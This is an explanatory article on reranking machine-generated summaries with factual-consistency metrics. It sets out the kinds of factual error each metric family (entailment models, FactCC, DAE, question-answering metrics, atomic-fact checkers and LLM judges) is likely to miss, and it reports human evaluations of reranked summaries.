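# Reranking Summaries with Factual-Consistency Metrics, and the Errors Those Metrics Miss

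## What does it mean to rerank summaries by factual consistency?

Automatic summarisation turns a document, called the source, into a shorter text that keeps its main information. The source should support every claim in the summary. Most current summarisers are neural language models, and one model can write many different summaries of the same source, some of which get facts right that others get wrong. To rerank these candidates by factual consistency, a system scores each one with a consistency metric, a program that measures how well the source supports the candidate. The system then outputs the candidate with the highest score. Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) say in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness* that they were the first to do this with entailment models, which estimate the probability that one text follows from another.

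An extractive summariser copies passages, usually whole sentences, from the source and joins them. An abstractive one can use words and phrases that the source does not contain. Copying ensures a baseline of grammar and accuracy, as *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) notes, but only abstractive summarisers can paraphrase and generalise. *An Empirical Survey on Long Document Summarization* (Koh, Ju and colleagues, 2022) also describes hybrids, which extract the important content and then rewrite it. Rewording can introduce errors. When Falke and colleagues had crowdworkers check three systems' summaries of 100 news articles, 8% of the summaries from the system that copied most were incorrect, compared with 25% and 26% for the two more abstractive systems.

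Much of the research on consistency metrics uses two collections of news articles and summaries, CNN/DM and XSum. CNN/DM pairs online articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, which average 781 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), with summaries of three or four sentences. These summaries stay close to the articles. *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2018) found that only about 17% of their words, and 54% of their two-word sequences, were absent from the source. The same three researchers built XSum, which contains 226,711 BBC articles, each with the one-sentence introduction that a journalist wrote for it. In these introductions, 36% of the words and 83% of the two-word sequences are absent from the article.

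### Why a fluent summary can be wrong

In one news story from *Get To The Point*, Muhammadu Buhari, just elected president of Nigeria, expects his administration to thwart criminals and others who add to the country's instability. A baseline neural summariser turned this into a claim that the administration is confident it can "destabilize nigeria's economy". Falke and colleagues collected similar cases. In one summary, Prince George "is due to give birth to her second child", when he was actually about to become an older brother. In another, the summariser dropped an "if", so police training materials that a judge might approve were described as already approved. All of these sentences stay on topic, and a reader who hadn't seen the articles would have no reason to doubt the ones about Nigeria and the police.

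Part of the explanation lies in training. A summariser writes one token at a time, and it learns by imitating human-written reference summaries. See and colleagues give the standard loss, the quantity that training reduces:

loss = −(1/T) · Σ log P(wₜ)

Here T is the length of the reference, wₜ is its token at position t, and P(wₜ) is the probability the model gave to that token. The sum depends only on these probabilities, not on how the model distributes the rest. If the reference has "approved", the loss is the same whether the model puts its remaining probability on "cleared" or on "rejected", although "cleared" would be harmless and "rejected" would reverse the story.

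The reference summaries are another cause of unsupported facts in generated summaries. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) asked three annotators to read the human-written references for 500 XSum articles. In 76.9% of the references, all three marked at least one word as unsupported by the article. An XSum reference is the article's introduction, and journalists put facts there that the body never repeats. A model that imitates these introductions learns to add facts too, but without the journalist's knowledge of the event. For each of the four neural summarisers in the study, at least 73% of summaries contained unsupported words. Those systems were far weaker than current ones, so their percentages are out of date.

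### Support in the source and truth in the world

A summary is factually consistent if the source supports every claim in it, whether or not the claims are true. Maynez and colleagues give the example of an article on Zac Goldsmith's selection as the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. Both the human reference and one language model's summary place the election in 2016. The year is correct, but the article never mentions it, so the claim is true but inconsistent. Conversely, if the article had misstated Goldsmith's party, a summary that repeated the mistake would be consistent but false. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) describes the article as the "world" for the purposes of summarisation.

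Researchers disagree on whether true additions are faults. Maynez and colleagues would accept them where they improve a summary, and *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) also allows that they could. The 2020 study gives little support for tolerating additions, since over 90% of the added content was erroneous. Of the best system's summaries, 26.9% were faithful to the article and only another 7.8% were unfaithful but true. Either way, a consistency metric is meant to count both the correct year and an invented one as unsupported, because its inputs are the source and the summary.

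Maynez and colleagues count a statement as supported if it paraphrases the document or if a reader can infer it from the document. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021) describes a summary that correctly gives the number of fugitives in a story as three, although the article never states the number. This summary is consistent by the definition above, but a metric that only searched the article for a matching number would mark it wrong.

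### One model, many candidates

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a decoding method chooses which one to write. Greedy search always takes the most probable token and produces one summary. Beam search keeps K partial summaries (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024, *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*). At each step, it extends each of them by every possible next token and keeps the K extensions with the highest total probability, until it has K complete summaries. The system normally outputs the most probable summary and discards the rest, whereas a reranker scores all K.

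Sampling instead draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, so every run can produce a different summary. The temperature τ controls how much the summaries vary by making each token's probability proportional to exp(s/τ), where s is the model's raw score for the token. As τ approaches 0, sampling becomes greedy search. At τ = 1 it uses the model's own probabilities, and higher values make them more even. Nucleus sampling draws only from the most probable tokens, using just enough of them for their probabilities to reach a chosen total.

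Generating N complete outputs and keeping the highest-rated one is called best-of-N, which *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) treats as a form of reranking. According to *LLM Post-Training* (2025), beam search looks for the most probable sequence, while best-of-N can find good outputs that are less probable but takes more computation. More varied candidates also include more bad ones. In *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023) had people rate summaries that BART, a summariser of that period, produced for 200 XSum articles. The raters found no factual error in 43.5% of the beam search summaries, but in only 32% of the nucleus sampling summaries.

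The case for reranking rests on another measurement by Wan and colleagues. As they widened the beam, the best consistency score among the candidates rose clearly, while the score of the most probable candidate barely changed. According to the metrics, then, the beam contained better-supported summaries than the one the model ranked most probable. Reranking can't always help, though. Falke and colleagues drew five candidates for each of 200 articles and found both a correct and an incorrect one for 107 of them. For the other 93, the candidates were either all correct or all incorrect, so reranking could not have replaced an incorrect summary with a correct one.

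Once a system has generated candidate summaries, a metric can be used to filter them, rerank them, or provide a training signal. A filter discards every candidate that scores below some threshold, which may leave nothing to output. A reranker always outputs the highest-scoring candidate, however low its score. A filter applies the same threshold to every article, so its scores must be comparable across articles, while a reranker only needs the right order among candidates for a single article. To use the metric for training, Wan and colleagues trained a summariser on the summaries that reranking had selected, so that it could later use greedy search alone. In reinforcement learning, as Welleck and colleagues describe it, the score is a reward that the model is trained to increase, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

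### The kinds of error

A single score doesn't show what is wrong with a summary, so Pagnoni and colleagues drew up a typology that sorts errors by whether they arise within one statement, in the links between statements, or in content that a reader cannot check against the source. In this typology, a statement has a predicate (what happened), participants, and circumstances such as time and place.

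The running example is a short text on vaccines. It reports that the FDA, the American drug regulator, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after the 2014 outbreak. Scientists had to sequence Ebola's DNA, then find possible vaccines, and finally run successful trials. The text adds that scientists think a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely within the year, although trials are under way. A different incorrect sentence about this text illustrates each type of error.

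| Error type | Wrong sentence | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation | "The Ebola vaccine was rejected by the FDA in 2019." | The predicate: the FDA approved it |
| Entity | "The COVID-19 vaccine was approved by the FDA in 2019." | A participant: it was the Ebola vaccine |
| Circumstance | "The first vaccine for Ebola was approved by the FDA in 2014." | The time: the approval came in 2019 |
| Coreference | "They say a vaccine for COVID-19 is unlikely to be ready this year." | "They" has nobody to refer to, because the sentence before it mentions only the Ebola approval |
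| Discourse link | Scientists must "show successful human trials, then sequence the DNA of the virus" | The order of the steps |
| Out-of-article | "China has already started clinical trials of the COVID-19 vaccine." | The source does not mention China |
| Grammatical | "The Ebola vaccine accepted have already started." | The sentence has no clear meaning to check |

Some of the types are broader than their examples. Entity errors include wrong attributes and swapped participants. Prince George giving birth is an entity error because the event is in the source but the summariser attached it to the wrong person. Circumstance errors cover manner and modality as well as time and place, so the lost "if" in the police story is probably one of them. Discourse errors, which consist of coreference and discourse-link errors, require more than one statement, so they can hardly occur in the single sentences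 of XSum. They can occur in an extractive summary that copies a sentence opening with "They" but omits the sentence that said who they were, so the claim by Koh and colleagues that extractive summaries are always consistent with their source needs qualification.

The error types are not always easy to tell apart. Pagnoni and colleagues used this typology to build FRANK, a dataset in which three annotators labelled each sentence of 2,250 summaries. When all three judged a sentence wrong, they agreed only moderately on the type of error, with a kappa of 0.39 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They often had difficulty deciding whether a wrong predicate or circumstance misreported the article or had no basis in it.

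Wrong numbers have no error class of their own. The wrong year in the table counts as a circumstance error because a date gives the time of an event. If the summary of the fugitive story had given four instead of three, the mistake would have been an entity error because the number describes the participants. The lack of a separate class matters in practice because Falke and colleagues list confused numbers among the common mistakes of summarisers. A metric's detection rate for entity errors, the share of them that it flags or scores down, combines wrong names with wrong amounts, so a metric can have a high rate and still be poor at detecting wrong numbers.

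Suppose a summariser produces two candidates for the vaccine text. In one, the FDA approves a COVID-19 vaccine in 2019, and in the other, the human trials come before the DNA sequencing. A metric that detects wrong names but not wrong order gives the second candidate the higher score, so the system outputs it. If a metric detects some types of error better than others, which errors remain in the summaries it scores highly?

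## How do the metrics score a summary, and what can each design not see?

Some of a metric's blind spots can be identified without an experiment, because they follow from which pieces of text the metric compares. If one summary gets a fact right and another gets it wrong, but the metric's calculation uses the same pieces of text for both, it must give them the same score, however good its underlying model is. When the calculation does include the words that distinguish the two summaries, the model may or may not respond to them, so a weakness there is only plausible until someone measures it.

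### Entailment between single sentences

An entailment model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and returns three probabilities: that the premise entails the hypothesis, that it contradicts it, and that it does neither. Falke and colleagues used only the first. Write N(d, s) for the probability that source sentence d entails summary sentence s. A summary S with sentences s₁ to sₙ then scores

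σ(S) = (1/n) · Σⱼ max_d N(d, sⱼ)

For each summary sentence, the metric takes the highest support score from any source sentence, since support from one place is enough. It then averages these scores across the summary, since every summary sentence needs support.

One of their examples shows how much depends on the entailment model. The source sentence reports that a home built for Malcolm Fraser, a former Australian prime minister, and his wife Tamie had opened for inspection a day after his death. One candidate sentence is correct: "the home was built for former prime minister malcolm fraser and his wife tamie". The other is wrong: "the home was built for inspection, just a day after his sudden passing". Five models gave these entailment probabilities:

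| Entailment model | Correct sentence | Wrong sentence |
|---|---|---|
| InferSent | 34% | 99% |
| Decomposable attention | 86% | 96% |
| Shortcut-stacked encoders | 54% | 99% |
| ESIM | 94% | 96% |
| BERT | 99% | 96% |

Only BERT, the one large pretrained language model among the five, scored the correct sentence above the wrong one, and by just three points. Deleting words from the source sentence can produce either candidate, so word overlap doesn't separate them. Falke and colleagues give reliance on overlap as one explanation for the wrong sentence's high scores.

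This failure comes from the models rather than the formula, since each model received every word it needed and a better one could separate the pair widely. But the formula's averaging does make BERT's narrow margin easy to lose. In a four-sentence summary, a three-point difference on one sentence changes the mean by less than one point, and small differences among the other sentences can outweigh that.

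The formula can't detect errors in the links between summary sentences, because it scores each sentence alone. For example, one summary of the vaccine text might open with "Scientists sequenced Ebola's DNA" and another with "The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine", and both might continue, "They say a vaccine for COVID-19 is unlikely to be ready this year." In the first summary, "they" refers to the scientists, as in the source. In the second, it refers to nobody, or to the FDA. The shared sentence adds the same amount to both scores, because N receives the same two strings each time. Likewise, the score of a sentence that opens with "as a result" can't depend on which cause the previous sentence gave. And since a mean ignores order, swapping two sentences doesn't change σ, even if it changes the apparent order of events.

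A false link inside one summary sentence may be easier to detect. The vaccine text lists the steps of development in a single sentence, so when a summary sentence puts the human trials before the DNA sequencing, the entailment model receives both orders as input. Whether its score reflects the difference needs testing. If the source describes the two events in separate sentences, no single premise contains the link, so a true link has as little support as a false one.

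Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, explained part of the trouble with earlier attempts by a mismatch in length. Entailment models mostly learn from pairs of single sentences, and they cope badly with a whole article as the premise. In one example, the third sentence of a summary had no support in the source, but a model that received the full source and the full summary returned an entailment probability of 0.91. Scoring every pair of sentences separately exposed the problem:

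| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Source sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Maximum | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

SummaC-ZS, the simpler version of the metric, takes the mean of the bottom row, 0.67. Without the third sentence, the summary would score 0.985. The calculation is the same as σ but uses a newer entailment model. Like any mean, it lets high scores offset low ones. Appending a sentence copied from the source, with an entailment probability close to 1, raises the score from 0.67 to about 0.75, even though the unsupported sentence remains.

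The other version, SummaC-Conv, replaces the maximum because a single mistaken entailment score can determine it. For each summary sentence, it sorts the scores from all the source sentences into 50 bins of equal width and counts how many fall in each. A small trained layer, with one weight per bin, turns the counts into a number, and the metric averages these numbers over the summary. On a benchmark of six datasets, this raised balanced accuracy from 72.1% to 74.4%. Balanced accuracy averages the share of consistent summaries and the share of inconsistent ones that a metric classifies correctly, so guessing gives 50%. The bins record how strong the support was but not where in the source it came from, and the metric still averages separate sentence scores. SummaC-Conv therefore also fails to check the links between sentences.

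A metric could avoid this blind spot by scoring the whole summary at once, and Laban and colleagues measured how that affects accuracy. With an entailment model trained on one standard dataset, MNLI, the zero-shot version reached 70.3% on sentence pairs but only 56.4% on full texts. With a stronger model, trained on both MNLI and a second dataset, VitaminC, it reached 72.1% on both. Splitting only the summary and leaving the source whole gave 73.1%, so with the stronger model, scoring the whole summary against the whole source lowered this version's accuracy by at most one percentage point. A metric can therefore keep the links with little loss of accuracy, though these results don't prove that the model used them.

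Splitting the source into sentences also causes a problem when a summariser fuses two of them into one, as often happens, because neither source sentence alone entails the result. Using blocks of two neighbouring source sentences raised SummaC-Conv only from 74.4% to 74.7%, and such blocks can't capture fused facts that come from sentences further apart.

### Classifiers trained on artificial errors

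In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019), Kryściński, McCann and colleagues also considered comparing sentence pairs too narrow, because a summary sentence may paraphrase several parts of a source and source sentences refer back to one another. Their metric, FactCC, compares one summary sentence with the entire source. No large set of human-labelled examples existed to train it, so they built a training set of about a million altered and unaltered news sentences.

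The procedure starts by drawing a random sentence from an article. The sentence itself counts as consistent, and so does a paraphrase, which they obtained by machine-translating the sentence into another language and back. Then come the deliberate errors:

- Entity swap: another name from the same article replaces a name, so that "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" becomes "Charlton coach Bordeaux".
- Number swap: another number or date from the article replaces the original, so that a lien of $12.6 million becomes one of $3.45 million.
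- Pronoun swap: "his estranged wife" becomes "your estranged wife".
- Negation: "Snow was predicted" becomes "Snow wasn't predicted".

The procedure also duplicates or deletes random words, without changing the label, to make the classifier robust to clumsy output. A version of BERT then learns to distinguish consistent sentences from inconsistent ones.

The list shows which errors the classifier was trained on. One test article reported that the blues musician B.B. King was back home after a hospital stay, according to his daughter's publicist, Angela Moore. A summariser wrote that Moore "was back home resting". A variant of FactCC that also highlights the suspect words classified this as inconsistent, and the mistake closely resembles an entity swap. The training data covers other kinds of error poorly or not at all. Negation is the only operation that targets the verb, so no example turns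 "approved" into "rejected". Numbers are replaced with other numbers from the article, so a slight misstatement, such as $12.8 million for $12.6 million, appears only by coincidence. Wrong names also come from the article, so the classifier isn't trained on people and places that a summariser invents.

These gaps don't prove that FactCC misses such errors, because a classifier can generalise beyond its training examples, but the available evidence suggests that FactCC generalises poorly. When Laban and colleagues ran it on their benchmark, its balanced accuracy was 75.9% on the test set that FactCC's developers had labelled, but 59.4% on FRANK and 57.6% on the XSum summaries from Maynez and colleagues. In *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment*, Goyal and Durrett (2020) isolated the effect of artificial errors by training a model on sentences in which they had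 randomly swapped words of the same grammatical category. The model scored 98.5% on new sentences with swapped words and 71.6% on sentences that a paraphrasing model had written. It had learned to treat unfamiliar wording as error, so it scored only 29.6% on sentences that merely used synonyms, all of which were correct.

FactCC compares the full source with one summary sentence at a time, so it has no access to the earlier summary sentences that show what a pronoun refers to or which event "then" follows. Kryściński and colleagues acknowledge that their setting doesn't handle wrong temporal order or wrong coreference between summary sentences.

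### Entailment between pairs of words

A sentence-level score doesn't locate the error, and it can stay high when only one relation in a long sentence is wrong. The metric that Goyal and Durrett built, DAE (for dependency arc entailment), makes the unit much smaller. It starts from a dependency parse, which represents a sentence as arcs between pairs of words, each with a label such as subject or object. A pretrained language model encodes the source and the summary sentence together. For each arc a in the summary sentence, a classifier then takes the encodings of the two words and of the label and returns p(a), the probability that the source supports that relation. With A as the set of scored arcs, the sentence gets

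F = (1/|A|) · Σ p(a)

In the sentence about Prince George giving birth, one arc makes George the subject of something the source attributes to the duchess, and that arc gets its own score. In principle, one unsupported arc makes the whole sentence wrong, so the sentence should get its lowest arc score. Goyal and Durrett found the minimum too unstable and used the mean instead. With the mean, a sentence with one clear error can still score 0.9 if it has ten arcs, or 0.95 if it has twenty.

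To produce training labels without human annotators, a paraphrasing model wrote ten versions of each of 20,000 sentences. The labeling assumed that the least probable versions contained the mistakes. Dependency arcs in those versions counted as unsupported if they were absent from the original, a reference paraphrase and the most probable version. Arcs found in the original or the reference counted as supported. The labels agreed with a manual check 82% of the time. The main reason arcs were wrongly labeled as supported was that they matched the original exactly but stood in a different context.

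That weakness matters for the police story with the missing "if". The summary still has a federal judge approving the training materials, and those relations also occur in the source, but the summary has dropped the condition attached to them. DAE scores only the arcs in the summary, so it has no arc to mark down for a missing word. Even when a connective is present, DAE doesn't score it directly, because Goyal and Durrett leave out eight types of arc that they consider weakly tied to meaning. These include auxiliary verbs and the arcs that attach words such as "if" and "because" to their clauses. They also say that their arcs don't mark negation or quantity words such as "all".

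DAE could still detect the lost "if", because its language model encodes the full source sentence and could lower the scores of the surrounding arcs, although the training data often reward an exact match. DAE is more limited on links between sentences, because no arc can join two sentences. Even so, it correlated better with discourse errors than any other metric that Pagnoni and colleagues tested, possibly because some of those errors also leave a wrong relation inside a sentence.

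### Questions and short answers

A different approach turns the summary into a quiz. A question generator writes questions about it, a question-answering model answers each one from the summary and again from the source, and the metric compares the two sets of answers. If the summary is consistent, they should agree. QAGS, which Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, introduced, works in four steps:

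1. A language-processing tool extracts named entities and noun phrases from the summary. These are the possible answers.
2. For ten of them, a generator writes ten questions each. After removing poor ones, the metric keeps the 20 most probable.
3. A question-answering model answers every question twice, by copying a span of words from the summary and a span from the source.
4. The metric compares each pair of answers by their shared words, using F1, and averages over the questions.

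F1 combines the proportion of the first answer's words that appear in the second with the proportion of the second's words that appear in the first. It ranges from 0 for no shared words to 1 for identical answers.

Wang and colleagues use a report on a rugby league match between Leeds and Castleford as an example. In the article, Joel Moon scored his first try of the season. The summary credits the try to Kevin Sinfield, whom the article mentions because he is retiring. For the question "Who scored their first try of the season?", the answer is "Kevin Sinfield" from the summary and "Joel Moon" from the source. The answers share no words, so the question scores 0. The second question is who went to "Leeds Rhino" for the first time. The answer from the summary is "Ryan Hall", but the source, in which Hall went to the sin-bin, gives no answer. For the third question, "How many matches did they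 win?", the answer from both is "six matches", which scores 1. If the unanswerable question counts as 0, the average score is one third.

The question generator introduced the word "win" in the third question, although the article reports an unbeaten run of six matches, not six wins. The answering model still returned "six matches", and the metric compares only answers, so the verb went unchecked. The same could happen if a summary claimed that the FDA had rejected the Ebola vaccine and the question was what the FDA rejected in 2019. The metric would register an error if the answering model found no answer in the source. But if the model matched on "FDA" and "2019", it would return the vaccine, and the false claim would score 1.

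By design, QAGS never uses a verb or a connective such as "because" as an answer. A wrong relation or a wrong link between sentences can therefore lower the score only indirectly, by making a question unanswerable or changing who or what answers it. The question generator and the answering model receive more than one sentence, so QAGS has access to material that FactCC lacks. But a question about a cause would usually need a clause as its answer, and QAGS doesn't use clauses as answers either. We would therefore expect QAGS to be weak at detecting discourse errors, and Pagnoni and colleagues found that both it and FEQA, another question-answering metric, were poor at this.

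F1 compares answers word by word, even when they contain numbers. "Five matches" against "six matches" scores 0.5 because one of the two words is the same. "Six hundred matches" against "six matches" scores 0.8, although the mistake is far larger. If one question in 20 concerns the error, a wrong name can lower the summary's score by 0.05 and the five-for-six mistake by only 0.025. Requiring identical answers would remove the partial credit, but in tests by Wang and colleagues it lowered the correlation with human judgements on CNN/DM from 0.55 to 0.46 and made almost no difference on XSum.

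A question-based metric also misses any error that its questions don't cover. On CNN/DM, its correlation with human judgements was 0.42 with five questions, 0.55 with 20 and 0.58 with 50, so adding questions helps, but with diminishing returns.

FEQA follows the same basic steps. According to *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021), both metrics check consistency at the level of entities, which makes their scores easier to interpret than those of entailment models, but they take a lot of computation. QuestEval adds questions about the source. A summary can then lose points for leaving out a fact even if it contains nothing false, so the score mixes consistency with coverage. A reranker that uses QuestEval might choose a candidate because it is more complete. QAFactEval is a later metric in this family.

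Speed matters for reranking because the metric has to score every candidate. On one GPU, Laban and colleagues measured about 430 documents per minute for SummaC, 34 for FEQA and 23 for QuestEval. If scoring time grows in proportion to the number of candidates, then with 16 candidates per article, SummaC could handle about 27 articles per minute and QuestEval between one and two.

### Trained scorers and atomic facts

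More recent metrics often use a single model trained to score a claim directly against its source. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) describes three. AlignScore uses a version of the language model RoBERTa fine-tuned on a range of tasks to estimate how well two texts align, along with a method for splitting the texts and aggregating the scores. MiniCheck uses Flan-T5, fine-tuned on a synthetic dataset created for the purpose. UniEval uses T5 to answer yes-or-no questions about several qualities of a text, including consistency.

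As with the older metrics, a scorer that cuts a summary into pieces and scores each one separately can't check a link between pieces. If the scorer receives the whole summary, or the link lies within one piece, whether it detects a false link depends on its training. A model trained on many false causal claims may learn to detect them, but one trained on swapped names may not. FactCC and the word-swapping experiment are reasons to check what a synthetic dataset contains before trusting a model trained on it. Ramprasad and Wallace also found that harmless rewording could shift some trained scorers' results more than correcting an error did.

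FENICE and FIZZ instead divide the summary more finely, into atomic facts, which are short statements that each make one claim. An entailment model then checks each statement against the source. This helps when a sentence mixes true and false claims, because a sentence-level score would combine them. For example, "The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2014" splits into an approval, which the source supports, and a date, which it doesn't. Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization*, chose these two metrics to measure consistency with the source in a recent reranker, and regarded them as the state of the art as of January 2025.

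Connectives are harder to split into atomic facts. Suppose a summary states that scientists sequenced Ebola's DNA after the trials had succeeded. The obvious atomic facts are that scientists sequenced the DNA and that the trials succeeded. The source supports both, and neither contains "after", the only false part of the sentence. A correct version with "before" would yield the same two facts and so the same score. In that case, the metric's design makes it miss the error, whichever entailment model it uses.

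The splitting step could avoid this loss by producing a third statement, that the sequencing came after the trials. The entailment model could then reject that statement as false, provided it received a part of the source that mentions both events. Links expressed with "because" are harder to preserve. A causal claim has to include both the cause and the effect, so it is hardly shorter than the original sentence, and an instruction to write short, separate facts discourages keeping it. How often a given splitter drops such links would have to be measured.

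Splitting a summary into atomic facts can also create errors. The source in the police story says that new cadets could take certain courses if a judge approves the materials. A summary that repeats this correctly might yield the fact "A judge approves the materials", which the source doesn't support. The metric would then penalise the summary for a claim it never made, but wouldn't penalise a competing candidate that left out the courses altogether.

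### Language models as judges

An LLM judge needs no special architecture. The prompt contains the source, the summary and an instruction to rate consistency, and the model writes a rating. Ramprasad and Wallace used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and asked it for a direct assessment of the summary. Because the prompt includes every sentence in order, with all its connectives, pronouns and numbers, any two different summaries produce different prompts, and the strict kind of blind spot doesn't arise.

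A single rating for a long summary doesn't show which claims the model checked, or whether it checked any of the links between them. Asking the model to list the claims first and then rate each one would give a clearer record, but splitting the summary this way would again lose connectives.

A judge's knowledge from training can also interfere with the comparison. The summary that dated Zac Goldsmith's mayoral election to 2016 was true but had no support in the article. An entailment model that works through sentence pairs should find no source sentence with the year, but a general language model may have encountered the election in its training data and accept the date as correct. Ramprasad and Wallace found such interference in GPT-4o-mini, which separated supported from unsupported summaries less well when the source contradicted what the model had learned.

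The table sets out what each family compares and which errors one should expect it to miss.

| Family | Unit checked | Limit that follows from the design | Plausible weakness, to be measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence entailment (σ, SummaC) | One summary sentence against single source sentences | References, order and causes across summary sentences | Wrong relations built from the source's own words |
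| Classifier trained on artificial errors (FactCC) | One summary sentence against the whole source | References, order and causes across summary sentences | Changed verbs, slightly wrong numbers, invented names |
| Dependency entailment (DAE) | One relation between two words | No arc joins two sentences | Lost conditions, negation, quantity words |
| Question answering (QAGS, FEQA, QuestEval, QAFactEval) | Short answers from summary and source | In QAGS, no answer is a verb or connective | Wrong relations, causal and temporal links, small numeric errors |
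| Trained scorers (AlignScore, MiniCheck, UniEval) | A claim or summary against the source | Links across any point where the metric splits the summary | Error types missing from the training data |
| Atomic facts (FENICE, FIZZ) | One short statement against the source | Any link that the splitting step drops | Causal claims, conditions that become assertions |
| LLM judge | The whole summary against the whole source | None of this kind | Links the model doesn't check, true claims that the source lacks |

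## Does choosing the top-scoring summary reduce factual errors?

Choosing the top-scoring summary sometimes reduces factual errors. When people checked the selected summaries, they found fewer errors in several experiments, no clear change in others, and a small increase in one. Metric scores usually rose regardless of what people found, so this section presents metric scores and human findings separately.

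### The first experiments with entailment models

Falke and colleagues took five candidate summaries for each CNN/DM article from a beam of 100. Crowdworkers labelled all 1,000 summaries, and a summary counted as incorrect if any of its sentences was incorrect. The comparison covers only the 107 articles with both correct and incorrect candidates, so a perfect reranker would have chosen no incorrect summaries. Each of the five entailment models ranked the candidates by σ, the averaged entailment score.

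| Selection by | Incorrect outputs | Incorrect replaced by correct | Correct replaced by incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original beam order | 42.1% | – | – |
| Random choice | 50.7% | 16 | 26 |
| Decomposable attention | 51.4% | 13 | 23 |
| Shortcut-stacked encoders | 45.8% | 18 | 22 |
| ESIM | 39.3% | 23 | 20 |
| InferSent | 38.3% | 24 | 20 |
| BERT | 28.0% | 25 | 10 |

Reranking with BERT corrected 25 outputs and spoiled 10. If reranking were as likely to harm as to help, a split at least this uneven would occur in fewer than 2% of such experiments, so the benefit is probably real. ESIM and InferSent corrected almost as many outputs as BERT but spoiled twice as many, for a net gain of three or four articles. The other two models did worse than the original order. That order was better than a random choice, and σ does not use it, so reranking with a weak metric can lose more information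 than it adds.

The drop from 42.1% to 28.0% also looks larger than it would in use, because it excludes the 93 articles on which reranking could make no difference. Over all 200 articles, BERT's net gain of 15 articles is 7.5 percentage points.

For the final test, Falke and colleagues reranked all 100 beam candidates for each of 100 new articles and had crowdworkers check the outputs. The share of summaries with errors rose from 26% to 29%, as reranking improved 11 summaries and made 14 worse. Chance could easily produce that split, so the test gives no sign of a benefit but doesn't establish harm. It was also a harder test, because with 100 candidates the metric has more chances to overrate a bad one.

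The model in that test was ESIM, which had come third of the five on the validation articles. Falke and colleagues' fine-tuned BERT wasn't yet available when they ran the manual check. Later accounts are less clear about which model was tested. Wan and colleagues, for example, write that the "best-ranking model" increased unfaithful summaries by 3%. ESIM did come first in a separate test on single sentences, which may explain the wording, but the reranker that had worked best on whole summaries was never run on the test articles.

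That separate test used 373 source sentences, each paired with a correct and an incorrect summary sentence about the same content. ESIM scored the incorrect sentence at least as high as the correct one in 32.4% of cases, and BERT did so in 35.9%. Crowdworkers chose wrongly in 16.1% of cases. BERT was slightly worse than ESIM at comparing sentences, although it had been much better at choosing summaries.

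Barrantes and Herudek (2020), in *Adversarial NLI for Factual Correctness in Text Summarisation Models*, suspected that the training data was at fault, since entailment models can score well by exploiting statistical patterns instead of reasoning. They added training examples from Adversarial NLI, a dataset that people built over three rounds by writing examples to defeat existing models. On the same 373 sentences, accuracy rose as follows:

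| Model | Trained on MNLI | Adversarial NLI added |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 71.3% | 75.3% |
| RoBERTa | 78.6% | 82.6% |
| XLNet | 79.4% | 81.0% |

RoBERTa came close to the crowdworkers' 83.9%. The new data explains only part of the progress since 2019, because the BERT model that Barrantes and Herudek trained on MNLI alone already beat the earlier BERT's 64.1%. They could only guess that a difference in implementation was the reason.

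In about two thirds of RoBERTa's remaining mistakes, the two sentences had similar probabilities. In a few, the wrong one was more than ten times as probable. In one source sentence, a man named Saleh talks about a masked militant who appears in several beheading videos. RoBERTa gave a much higher probability to a summary sentence saying that Saleh himself appears in the videos. As in the earlier example of the home "built for inspection", every word of the wrong sentence comes from the source, so stronger training hadn't removed the weakness. Barrantes and Herudek also didn't rerank whole summaries, and the mismatch between ESIM and BERT is a reason not to assume that a gain on sentence pairs would carry over.

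### Making candidates by swapping names and numbers

A reranker can't help when every candidate is wrong. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* describes a way to create better candidates from a single summary. The system uses a tagger to find the names and quantities in the summary, then looks for similar ones in the article. If it finds nothing similar, it writes new versions of the summary, each replacing the unsupported name or quantity with one of the same type from the article. For example, BART wrote that Ban Ki-moon was elected for a second term as UN Secretary-General in 2007. The article doesn't mention 2007 but does mention 21 June 2011, so one new version uses that date.

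Entailment models trained on MNLI chose poorly among versions that differ by only a word or two. The system therefore uses a classifier trained for this comparison. Its correct examples are XSum reference summaries whose names and quantities all occur in the article, and its incorrect examples are copies of them with one or more swapped. Besides the usual classification loss, training minimises

max(0, p₋ − p₊ + γ)

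where p₊ is the classifier's score for the correct version, p₋ is its score for the altered one, and γ is a chosen margin. This loss reaches zero only when the correct version leads by at least γ. The classifier then scores the original summary along with the new versions, and the highest score wins.

On XSum, this procedure changed 13.3% of BART's summaries. Two experts judged a random 95 of the changed ones before and after:

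| Judgement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the article | 23.8% | 59.5% |
| Contains content absent from the article | 71.7% | 9.2% |
| Misuses content from the article | 1.7% | 29.1% |

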